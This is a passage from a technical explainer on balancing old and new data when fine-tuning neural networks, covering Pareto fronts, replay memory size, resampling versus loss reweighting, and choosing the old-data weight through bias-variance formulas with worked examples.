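| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Network B is Pareto-optimal, since neither A nor C beats it on both datasets, but no weight w makes it the best choice. Its mixed loss is always 0.6, while at least one of the others has a mixed loss of 0.55 or less for every w. As w rises past 0.5, the best choice jumps from C to A. On the graph, B sits in a dent in the curve. Minimizing a weighted sum amounts to lowering a straight line as far as it can go while still touching the set of achievable points, and at its lowest position the line can't touch a point in a dent. According to *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), this holds for any choice of weights.

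A different objective, Chebyshev scalarization, can reach such points. It minimises the larger of the two weighted losses, and with equal weights it would select B. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) contrasts the points that the two objectives can reach.

The curve has no dents if both losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped as a function of the parameters. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) points out that in this case sweeping the weights should cover the whole curve, and that no algorithm can beat well-chosen weights once training has converged. Neural network losses are not convex, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

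*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows when the trade-off curve has dents for a two-layer linear network that shares one layer between several tasks. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do as well as possible on all of them at once. The trade-off curve then shrinks to a single point, which any positive weights reach, much as in the two-parameter example. With fewer units, the tasks compete for capacity, and weighted sums generally miss some of the balanced solutions. Hu and colleagues tested this on three robot-arm prediction tasks, using a network with a single shared unit and 100,000 random sets of weights. The solutions clustered where the network did well on only one or two tasks. Two algorithms that combine the task gradients in other ways found balanced solutions.

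This is less worrying for a mixture of one old and one new dataset. Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can reach the whole curve if the best predictions for every pair of tasks are positively correlated, or can be made so by flipping the signs of some of them. With two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough. In their model, the problem therefore arises only with three or more tasks, such as when an engineer weights several parts of the old data separately. The model also assumes that all tasks share the same inputs, but old and new data usually have different inputs. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which weighted sums matched or beat more complicated methods, and describes finding good weights with little computation as the main open problem.

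Hu and colleagues also show that choosing at random between two networks removes the dents. In the example above, sending half of the requests to A and half to C gives an average loss of 0.55 on both datasets, which is lower than B's. However, the owner has to keep both networks, and each user gets one that does poorly on one of the datasets.

### Spare capacity

How much a language model must forget to learn new data depends on whether it has spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a transformer with 6 million parameters to convergence on English and Spanish text, varying the proportion of Spanish. No proportion gave a low loss on both languages because the model was too small. Changing the proportion lowered the loss on one language and raised it on the other.

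They then compared two pretrained models of this size. One had been trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for efficient pretraining, and the other on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in all. They fine-tuned both on Spanish with the objective L_new + λL_old, where L_old penalised changes to the model's predictions on text it had generated itself. The first model improved on Spanish without getting worse on English. The second got worse on English as it improved on Spanish, and λ only determined the balance between the two.

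Marek and colleagues ran two further comparisons to separate the effects of size and training. In each, they fine-tuned on Spanish with different values of λ until the model reached a fixed target loss or had gone through the data 100 times. Every model reached the target with a weak penalty but forgot a lot of its English. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but kept the small or heavily trained models from reaching the target. Models with longer pretraining forgot more than others of the same size, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

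These results explain why a high weight on old data sometimes hurts learning on the new data and sometimes doesn't. In another experiment, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models of various sizes on mathematical text until the models reached a fixed loss. With λ = 10, which corresponds to w ≈ 0.91, most of the forgetting disappeared, and the penalty affected forgetting far more than model size did. A weight of 0.91 would make it very hard for a saturated model to learn something new, but these models could still reach the target loss on the new data.

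Some real models may also be close to saturation. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that transformers can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and note that developers train some small models, which are cheaper to run, on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. However, most of their experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring how much information the models held.

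### Replay and the learning rate

A low learning rate is another common way to limit forgetting. Many small steps cause less damage through curvature than a few large ones covering the same distance, but training takes longer.

Marek and colleagues measured how the learning rates in pretraining and fine-tuning affect forgetting. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English until the loss reached 3.2, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates until the Spanish loss was also 3.2. Lower fine-tuning rates reduced forgetting, with or without replay, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. A high learning rate during pretraining also reduced later forgetting. They link this to earlier findings that high rates lead to flatter minima, where the old loss rises less as the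 parameters move.

They then compared how long each run took to reach the Spanish target. The replay runs mixed old and new text in the same batches and used the ordinary next-token loss on all of it. Without replay, training at a high learning rate was fast but caused a lot of forgetting. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and reach the target quickly while forgetting little, probably because the old examples in each batch start to repair the damage from the previous step. Replay therefore adds some computation to each step but can reduce the total, because the run needs fewer steps.

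This also affects how to compare values of w. An engineer who tests w = 0 and w = 0.2 at the same very low learning rate may find little difference, because the low rate already prevents much of the forgetting. The benefit of replay may appear only at higher rates, which would risk too much forgetting without it.

### When a small memory increases forgetting

So far L_old has meant the average loss over all the old data. Many systems keep only a few old examples, called a memory or buffer, so the old-data term in their mixed loss is the average over those examples alone. The network can fit them well and still fit the rest of the old data poorly.

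*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) shows how replaying an example can move the error to a different one. For example, a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero. The old data contains the points (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), both with target 0, so the model fits it perfectly. The new point is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Gradient descent ends at the nearest parameters that fit the whole training set.

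| Old points replayed | Final parameters | Error on (1, 0, 0) | Error on (1, 1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Replaying (1, 1, 1) corrects the error on that point but creates one on (1, 0, 0), where there was none. If 90 of 100 old examples are copies of (1, 0, 0), the average squared error on the old data is 0.1 without replay and 0.225 with it. Changing w makes no difference, because every w between 0 and 1 leads to the same endpoint. The only remedy is to store a better selection of examples.

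Mahdaviyeh and colleagues extend this to long sequences of tasks. They construct sequences in which forgetting shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows, but stays at a fixed level if the model replays one badly chosen example during the last task. The data contains no noise, and one set of parameters fits every task.

Choosing the stored examples at random doesn't always avoid the problem. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, and that this can happen even when the number of replayed examples is proportional to the number of parameters. The explanation involves each task's free directions, along which the parameters can move without changing any of that task's predictions. As with the angles between inputs, forgetting is worst when the two tasks' free directions are about 45° apart. Replayed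 examples remove some of the new task's free directions, which can push a small angle closer to 45°. With enough examples, the model recovers the old solution and the forgetting disappears.

They also give two conditions under which replay can't increase forgetting in this setting. The first is that training on the new data alone causes no forgetting. The stored examples then have zero loss and produce no gradient, so replaying them has no effect. The second is that the smallest angle between the free directions of the two tasks is more than 45°. In that case, replaying any number of examples never increases forgetting, on average over the possible solutions. Calculating this angle requires the old data or a summary of it, so the conditions are more useful for understanding failures than for predicting them.

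Replaying a few old examples can also increase forgetting in nonlinear models. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on tasks built from their proof, and forgetting rose with a few replayed examples and then fell with more. They then trained a larger network on images of handwritten digits. When it learned to distinguish 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped. When it learned 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. They suggest that 0 and 6 look so alike that telling them apart depends heavily on which examples are replayed.

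### Memory size in larger experiments

All these tasks share a solution. *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami, 2024) instead studies linear models in which each task has its own correct parameters, and derives an exact formula for expected forgetting. Suppose there are two tasks with 400 examples each, and their correct parameters are vectors of equal length, 60° apart. The unit in the table is the old-task error of a model whose parameters are all zero.

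| Old examples stored | Forgetting with 1,000 parameters | Forgetting with 10,000 parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.002 |

The smaller model gets worse as the memory grows because it has to fit conflicting examples exactly, which takes larger and larger changes as their number approaches the number of parameters. The larger model hardly forgets anything, so memory has little effect on it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where larger networks forgot less and gained less from stored examples. They suggest that an engineer with limited storage should consider using it for a bigger model instead of a bigger memory.

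The conflict arises partly because the model fits every example perfectly. If training stopped earlier, or the model had too few parameters to fit everything, the result would be a compromise that depends on w. These formulas are therefore a poor guide to language models, which don't normally fit their training text exactly.

Replay can also slow down learning of the new task. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, trained a network on 20 image-classification tasks in turn, with replay memories of different sizes. The network's error on the task it had just learned rose with the size of the memory. On the last task, the error was 1.01 without replay, and 1.05, 1.12 and 1.27 with memory settings of 5%, 10% and 50%.

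He and colleagues also derive a formula in which forgetting first falls and then rises as the memory grows, even when the tasks are similar and there is little noise. The rise is less alarming than it sounds, because they measure forgetting as the change in old-task error since the model first learned the task, and in their formula a larger memory also lowers that starting error. If the tasks are identical and free of noise, the final error on the old task keeps falling as the memory grows.

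Keeping all the old data doesn't always prevent forgetting either. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analyse a small network whose training examples each contain a useful signal and random noise. After each new task, the network trains on the data from every task so far, with equal weight on each, so by the tenth task the first has a weight of only 0.1. They prove that the network can still forget an early task if the noise it memorises from later tasks outweighs the early task's signal. But if later tasks share features with an earlier one that the network failed to learn, continued replay can strengthen the common signal until the network learns it. Their analysis suggests putting tasks with strong signals first.

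The mixed loss trains on old and new data at the same time, which may not be best. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with learning the new task first and then revisiting the old ones in sequence, which is equivalent to setting w to 0 and later to 1. According to He and colleagues, the sequential method does better when the tasks differ substantially.

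These theorems show that replay can do harm, but the harm seems to be uncommon with memories of a reasonable size. *Neural Succession* (2026) tested 20 changes from one task to another, with between 0 and 1,000 stored examples in steps of 25. Forgetting fell as the memory grew in all 20. Every network met a 10% forgetting criterion with at most 325 stored examples, and the median was 100. The first few examples helped most where forgetting without replay was worst. However, the smallest memory contained 25 examples, so these experiments couldn't have detected the harm that Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found with two.

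A small memory may also preserve more than is visible in the test scores. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found that even small memories kept the network's internal features separable for old classes, but much larger ones were needed to prevent errors at the output layer, which turns those features into an answer. With a small memory, much of the remaining forgetting may therefore be in the output layer, which takes far less computation to retrain than the whole network.

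## Sampling old data more often versus weighting its loss more heavily

An engineer can raise the old-data weight w by drawing old examples more often, multiplying their loss by a larger number, or both. Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, point out that most recipes for training on mixed data use one number per dataset to set both its influence on the objective and how often training draws from it. Sampling old data more often and weighting its loss more heavily can produce the same w and still train different networks.

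### Converting between the two

Let p be the replay share, the fraction of training examples that come from the old data. Let m_old and m_new be the loss multipliers, the factors that the training code applies to each dataset's losses. The expected loss on a batch is then

p × m_old × L_old + (1 − p) × m_new × L_new

Dividing by the sum of the two coefficients turns this into the mixed loss, with

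w = p × m_old / (p × m_old + (1 − p) × m_new)

If the multipliers are equal, w is simply p. The table shows several ways to reach w = 0.5.

| Replay share p | m_old | m_new | Old-data weight w | Sum of coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.571 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.98 |

In plain gradient descent, the sum of the coefficients scales every step, so the effective learning rate in the second row is 75% higher than in the first. Choosing m_old = w/p and m_new = (1 − w)/(1 − p), as in the third row, keeps the sum at 1, so changing p doesn't also change the effective learning rate.

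### The same average gradient with more noise

All the rows of the table give the same average gradient, up to a scale factor equal to the sum of the coefficients, but the gradients of individual batches vary by different amounts. Suppose training has reached the balance point for w = 0.5, where every old example has a gradient of +1 and every new example −1. With p = 0.5 and batches of one example, each step uses a gradient of +1 or −1, and the variance is 1. With p = 0.01, the multipliers that keep the sum at 1 are 50 for old examples and 0.505 for new ones. The gradient is then −0.505 in about 99 steps out of 100 and +50 in the other. The average is still zero, but the variance is about 25.

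An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show how this noise limits the learning rate. In their one-parameter example, the loss has two valleys, one for each group of data, and the deeper valley belongs to a group that is rare in the training set. If the code samples that group in proportion to its intended weight w, training can stay in the deeper valley at learning rates up to 2. Weighting the losses instead lowers the limit to 2p/w, where p is the group's share of the draws. With p = 0.1 and w = 0.6, the limit is one third. In a simulation at a learning rate of 0.5, the weighted run left the deeper valley within a few steps, while the resampled run stayed there.

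They found the same ordering in small networks trained with Adam. One network predicted which bank customers would take out a term deposit, and about one in nine did. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of customers and 0.5 for a random one, was 0.928 without any correction, 0.931 with loss multipliers and 0.952 with repeated sampling of the rarer group. Repeating the rare examples also enlarged the dataset, so the five passes over it probably meant more training steps, which may explain part of this gain. On a house-price task, resampling gave errors 12–15% lower than multipliers did. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) also reports that training on several datasets works better in practice when the weights act as sampling probabilities.

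These results suggest setting p close to w, though the best choice depends on how much the gradients vary within each dataset. Salmani and colleagues prove that, for a fixed w, the noise is lowest when the number of examples drawn from each dataset is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its gradients. If the standard deviations are equal, p should equal w. If the old gradients have twice the standard deviation of the new ones, then for w = 0.5 two thirds of each batch should be old, with multipliers of 0.75 on the old data and 1.5 on the new. Adjusting p in this way matters little when the datasets are alike. This form of sampling did not help on images of handwritten digits, where the two groups differed only in how many labels were wrong.

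### Repetition and lost variety

When the old dataset is small, setting p equal to w makes training longer or leaves out new data. Suppose again that there are 1,000 old examples and 99,000 new ones, with w = 0.5. At p = 0.5, one pass over the new data also requires 99,000 draws from the old data, so the network trains on each old example 99 times and training takes about twice as long. If training is limited to 100,000 examples, the network trains on only about half of the new data. With p = 0.01 and m_old = 99, it trains on every example once for the same w, but the gradients are noisier. The multiplier of 99 doesn't add variety, since L_old is an average over the same 1,000 examples in both cases.

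Another way to balance two datasets is to discard part of the larger one. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) compared this with loss multipliers for retraining only the last layer of a classifier when one class is rare. Multipliers gave lower error on whichever class had the higher error, and their advantage grew as the number of parameters approached the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, cutting the common class to the size of the rare one leaves only two examples per parameter.

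Their formula also shows that correcting for the counts alone isn't enough. In the same example, the common class is four times as large as the rare one, but the multiplier that equalises the two error rates is 7. That multiplier approaches 4 only as the number of examples per parameter grows. The formula assumes squared-error loss and data from two bell curves, but in their tests on photographs of faces, the multiplier needed was also larger when there were fewer examples.

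### Where the intended weight gets lost

The conversion formula assumes that the code multiplies each example's loss by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the batch size. Other ways of averaging give a different w from the same settings. The table assumes batches of 32 examples drawn at random, with p = 0.01, m_old = 99 and m_new = 1, so 72% of batches contain no old examples.

| How the code averages | Old-data weight w |
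| --- | --- |
| Adds the multiplied losses and divides by the batch size | 0.50 |
| Adds the multiplied losses and divides by the sum of the multipliers in the batch | 0.21 |
| Averages each dataset's losses separately, then applies the multipliers | 0.96 |

Dividing by the sum of the multipliers shrinks the loss on exactly those batches that contain old data. Averaging each dataset separately removes most of the effect of p, because a single old example in a batch of 32 then counts as much as the 31 new ones, even before the multiplier is applied. Salmani and colleagues use separate averages but fix the number of examples from each dataset in every batch, so every batch has both terms and w = m_old/(m_old + m_new) whatever the value of p. An engineer who mixes in 20% old data and adds the two averages with equal weight sets w to 0.5, not 0.2.

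A language model's loss is an average over tokens, and fine-tuning code usually masks the prompt so that only the response's tokens count. If half of the examples are 2,000-token documents from the old data and the other half are new questions with 100-token answers, the old data contributes about 95% of the tokens in the loss. The p in the formula should therefore be the old data's share of the unmasked tokens. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how a dataset's share of all tokens differed from its share of the tokens in the loss in their training runs. In a mixture with equal numbers of knowledge and mathematics tokens, mathematics made up 43.6% of the tokens in the loss, and in a 7:1 mixture it made up 9.9% instead of 12.5%.

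Optimisers such as Adam divide out the size of the gradients, so multiplying every loss by the same constant has almost no effect, and the sum of coefficients in the first table no longer matters. Adam can also cancel the multiplier on one dataset. Suppose that only the old data affects a parameter, and that a batch contains old data with probability p. When it does, the parameter's gradient is m_old × g. The average gradient is therefore p × m_old × g, and the root-mean-square gradient is √p × m_old × g. Adam's step is roughly proportional to the ratio of the two, which is √p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.25 makes the parameter's steps five times as large, whereas changing m_old does nothing.

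Most parameters respond to both datasets, and for those the loss multiplier still shifts the balance between old and new data. But Li and colleagues note that a multiplier is exactly equivalent to a separate learning rate for each dataset only under plain gradient descent.

### Knowledge and mathematics text at seven to one

Li and colleagues tested how far the effects of loss weight and amount of data can be separated in language models. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch four times, each time on 30 billion tokens. Of these, 26.25 billion came from web documents, which they call knowledge, and 3.75 billion from mathematics problems with worked solutions. The runs differed only in the order of the data or the weight on the mathematics loss. They measured knowledge with MMLU and mathematics with GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. The last column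 shows how far the score on the first subject fell after training switched to the second.

| Training recipe | MMLU | GSM8K | Drop on the first subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 | 1.63 points on MMLU |
| Mathematics, then knowledge | 31.78 | 0.76 | 17.74 points on GSM8K |
| Both mixed throughout | 31.40 | 27.67 | – |
| Both mixed, mathematics loss doubled | 32.27 | 38.59 | – |

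In both orders, the model got worse at the subject it trained on first, but the decline was far greater when that subject was mathematics. The learning rate probably contributed. It rose over the first 20,000 steps and then fell until the end, and the 3.75 billion mathematics tokens took only about 7,000 steps. A model that started with mathematics therefore went on to a much longer stage at higher learning rates, whereas one that ended with mathematics trained on it when the learning rate was already low, which limits forgetting.

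Mixing the data avoided the collapse but left the model 9 points lower on GSM8K than the run that ended with mathematics. Doubling the mathematics loss raised its share of the total weight from 9.9% to 18% and improved both scores beyond the best that either staged run reached at any point (31.85 and 37.91).

The gain on GSM8K is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. The gain on MMLU is less than one point and comes from single runs, but it recurred with two other optimisers: 0.73 points with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and 0.83 with the paper's own optimiser. But with AdamW, the run that trained on knowledge data last scored slightly higher on MMLU than the reweighted run, 32.28 against 32.03.

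Larger multipliers on the mathematics loss kept raising the GSM8K score but eventually lowered knowledge, as measured by MMLU. With a multiplier of seven, GSM8K reached 48.98 while MMLU fell to 31.19, slightly below its score with plain mixing. At a 3:1 mixture, doubling the mathematics loss raised GSM8K from 43.67 to 51.40 and left MMLU almost unchanged.

The same experiments can directly test whether w alone determines the result, because three of the runs have the same weight on mathematics under the conversion formula.

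| Knowledge to mathematics | Multiplier on mathematics | Weight on mathematics | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7:1 | 7 | 43.6% | 31.19 | 48.98 |
| 3:1 | 3 | 43.6% | 31.75 | 56.71 |
| 1:1 | 1 | 43.6% | 31.67 | 59.89 |

The GSM8K score rose by 11 points as the mathematics text grew from 3.75 billion to 15 billion tokens, without a loss of knowledge. A loss multiplier recovered about two thirds of the gap between the plain 7:1 and 1:1 mixtures, so it only partly replaced additional text. The comparison puts the multipliers at a slight disadvantage because they took effect only after the first 20,000 of 57,220 steps.

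Li and colleagues also prove that changing the mixture can't do everything that reweighting can. They consider two linear regression tasks whose inputs lie in separate directions, so that a step on one task never affects the other. Training runs for a fixed number of steps on batches of fixed size. Changing the mixture leaves both tasks with the same learning rate, whereas reweighting keeps the mixture and tunes a separate rate for each task. In this setting, no other mixture, at any shared rate, can match or beat the reweighted result on both tasks at once.

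The proof relies on a task's best achievable loss falling as its share of the batch grows, because more examples make its gradient less noisy. Any change to the mixture takes examples away from one of the tasks, whose best achievable loss then rises above what reweighting had already reached. This doesn't imply that reweighting beats a better mixture on both tasks, and the 1:1 run above shows that more data can still give a better result on one of them. The proof also assumes that the tasks never interfere, which excludes the conflicts behind most forgetting, so the evidence for real networks has to come from the experiments. Finding a good multiplier takes several runs, so the paper proposes an automatic rule for setting it.

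### Networks that fit all their training data

Other research suggests that loss multipliers can stop working altogether. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with relative weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had vanished for most of the weights. Networks trained with different weights gave the same label to 82% of the test images, close to the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

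The explanation is the shape of the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm introduced at the start. When the network classifies an example correctly by a margin z, this loss is roughly e^(−z). Multiplying it by m gives e^(−(z − ln m)), so a multiplier of 100 is equivalent to reducing the margin by 4.6. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the outputs, so the margins grow without limit and a fixed shift of 4.6 matters less and less. In linear models, the boundary between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest training points, and its position depends only on where those points are. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed this explanation into a formal theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

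Repeating examples has the same limitation. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and that copies of a point don't move the decision boundary. Removing examples is different because it changes which points are in the training data. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the predictions shifted towards the other, and weighting the loss to compensate for the imbalance did not shift them back.

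Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls off like 1/z for large margins. Multiplying this loss by 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100, however large the margin grows, so the weights keep affecting training. With class weights, this loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy on image tasks where the network fitted all its training data. In their theoretical analysis, the best weight was much larger than the imbalance ratio. For a linear model with ten times as many examples of one class as the other, the weight on the smaller class should be around 1,000, the cube of the ratio.

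Stopping early is a simpler remedy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could distinguish the common digits from each other by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the time to learn each distinction depends on how much data supports it. Weighting evens out these times but doesn't change the final network.

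Loss weights also keep their effect when a network can't fit all its training examples. This is why Stromberg and colleagues found them useful in last-layer retraining, where there are more examples than parameters. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) restored some of the weights' effect by stopping the outputs from growing without limit, but dropout didn't restore it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated part of this work on the same image dataset and also found that the weights mattered mainly early in training and that L2 regularisation restored some of their effect.

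### Long fine-tuning on a small dataset

When a large model is fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, loss weights can stop mattering. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on 500 corrected mistakes for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each, with 90% of the examples drawn from old data (p = 0.9). The model sees each correction about 64 times and may well memorise them all. Their loss and gradient are then near zero, so raising their loss weight barely changes the result. If the corrections don't carry over to similar questions, the remedy is a more varied set of corrections.

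The effect of w on the old loss depends on how much old data there is. A large body of ordinary text supplies fresh examples at every step, and a model can't predict them perfectly, so the old loss keeps producing gradients and w continues to influence training. If the engineer has stored only 500 old examples, the model can memorise those too. The choice of w then mainly affects how quickly it memorises them, and what the model retains from its earlier training depends on which examples were stored. The same happens in the linear models of Mahdaviyeh and colleagues, where every w led to the same endpoint.

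Most fine-tuning runs stop well before that. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. The influence of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, whereas users of BERT normally stop after three or four. In a short run, the weight and the stopping point therefore both still matter, because the same w can give a different balance after three passes than after thirty. An engineer comparing values of w should record the held-out loss on both datasets throughout each run. Weight decay, which works much like the L2 penalty, can preserve some of the weights' influence in longer runs. But its strength then has to be chosen too, and Byrd and Lipton found no principled way to do so.

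## When old data also improves performance on the new data

When new data is scarce, giving old data a small weight in the loss can improve performance on both datasets. A network trained on a few thousand new examples learns chance patterns in that sample as well as real ones. Old data can reduce this overfitting, even if it comes from a somewhat different distribution.

### Bias and variance

A trained model's error on new data has two parts, variance and bias. Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample of new examples, since another sample would have produced different parameters. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many such samples. Training on old data as well reduces variance because there is usually much more of it, but adds bias because it pulls the model towards the solution of a different problem.

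Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, find the best balance between old and new data in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their "real" data, which is scarce and comes from the distribution of interest, corresponds to the new data here. Their "surrogate" data, which is cheaper and comes from elsewhere, corresponds to the old data and has weight w.

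Each data point is a list of d numbers. New points scatter around an unknown centre θ_new and old points around another centre θ_old, with a variance of 1 in every coordinate. The task is to estimate θ_new from n new points and m old ones. The loss on a point is its squared distance from the estimate, so the mixed loss is lowest at

(1 − w) × (mean of the new points) + w × (mean of the old points)

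The expected squared distance between this estimate and θ_new is

E(w) = w²B + w²d/m + (1 − w)²d/n

where B is the squared distance between the two centres. The first term is the bias from moving the estimate a fraction w of the way towards the wrong centre. The other two are variance. The mean of n points has an expected squared error of 1/n in each coordinate, or d/n in total, and multiplying the mean by 1 − w multiplies that error by (1 − w)².

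The derivative of E is 2w(B + d/m) − 2(1 − w)d/n, which is zero at

w* = (d/n) / (B + d/m + d/n)

The error on the new task is d/n when training on new data alone and B + d/m when training on old data alone. The best weight for the old data is therefore the first error divided by the sum of the two.

For example, let d = 100, n = 100, m = 10,000 and B = 1. Then d/n = 1, d/m = 0.01 and w* = 1/2.01, or about 0.50. The table also gives the error on the old task, which is the squared distance between the estimate and θ_old.

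| Old-data weight w | Error on the new task | Error on the old task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (new data alone) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 0.50 (best for the new task) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 (size-proportional pooling) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Raising w from 0 to 0.5 reduces the error on both the old and new tasks. Above 0.5, the old-task error keeps falling but the new-task error rises. An engineer who cares about both tasks therefore has no reason to choose a weight below w*. Weighting the two datasets in proportion to their size is hardly better for the new task than ignoring the old data, because the 10,000 old points far outweigh the 100 new ones.

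The choice of weight matters little in this example, since any w between 0.25 and 0.75 achieves about three quarters or more of the possible gain. But E(w) is symmetric around w*, so a weight above 2w* gives worse performance on the new task than using no old data.

### How the best weight depends on the amount of data

The best weight falls quickly as new data accumulates. The table keeps the other numbers the same and changes only n.

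| New points n | Best weight w* | Error with new data alone | Error at w* | Error with size-proportional pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.26 |

A weight of 0.5 halves the error with 100 new points but raises it from 0.1 to 0.28 with 1,000. An engineer who keeps collecting new data should therefore not reuse a weight that worked at the start, at least if the aim is performance on the new task.

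Adding old data helps much less than adding new data. At the best weight, m old points reduce the error as much as d/(B + d/m) additional new points would. In the example, 10,000 old points are equivalent to 99 new ones, and no number of old points can be equivalent to more than d/B = 100. Near that limit, old data can help much more only if it comes from a distribution closer to that of the new data.

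In this model the best weight is never zero, however far apart the two centres are. With B = 100, w* is about 0.01 and the error falls by 1%. Jain and colleagues connect this to Stein's paradox, the statistical result that moving a sample mean towards an arbitrary point by the right amount reduces its expected error. The right amount depends on B, which is unknown in practice, but Stein's analysis implies that one can get a good enough estimate from the data if d is at least 3.

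With unlimited old data, the mixed loss in this model amounts to the new loss plus a penalty of w/(1 − w) times the squared distance from θ_old. The old data then acts as a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting the new sample too closely.

### Choosing the weight on real data

For real models, Jain and colleagues propose a more general formula:

E(w) ≈ w²B + [w²(E_old − B)^(1/β) + (1 − w)²E_new^(1/β)]^β

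Every quantity except w and β is an excess error on the new task, meaning the error above the lowest achievable error. E_new is for a model trained only on the n new examples, and E_old is for a model trained only on the m old examples. B is the excess error that would remain after training on unlimited old data. The exponent β sets how fast errors fall with more data, so that ten times as much data divides the reducible part by 10^β. With β = 1, the formula reduces to the one for the Gaussian model.

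To use the formula, an engineer trains models on different amounts of new data alone and fits a curve to their errors, which gives β and the lowest achievable error. Doing the same with old data alone gives B. The engineer then puts these values into the formula and finds the w with the lowest predicted error, without training on any mixture of old and new data.

Suppose β = 0.5 and the excess error is 10 percentage points with new data alone and 12 with old data alone, 10 of which would remain with unlimited old data. The predicted excess error is lowest, at 7.6 points, when w ≈ 0.47. The simple ratio from the Gaussian model, E_new/(E_new + E_old), gives w ≈ 0.45, which works almost as well here. Jain and colleagues prove that this ratio is approximately optimal for smooth models with many more examples than parameters, provided the two distributions aren't too far apart.

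They tested the formula on several pairs of datasets, averaging ten runs for each setting:

- film reviews from IMDB as new data, with reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads as old data
- photographs from CIFAR-10 as new data, with photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different categories, as old data
- gene measurements from female cancer patients as new data, with those from male patients as old data

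The formula predicted how the error changed with the weight w for most combinations of dataset sizes. In the IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes experiment, adding old data without adjusting its weight could make the classifier worse, but with the best weight, more old data always helped.

The reviews also show that similarity is hard to judge by eye. With a linear classifier, the estimated B was 0.148 for Rotten Tomatoes and 0.101 for Goodreads, so by this measure the Goodreads book reviews were closer to IMDB's film reviews than the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews were.

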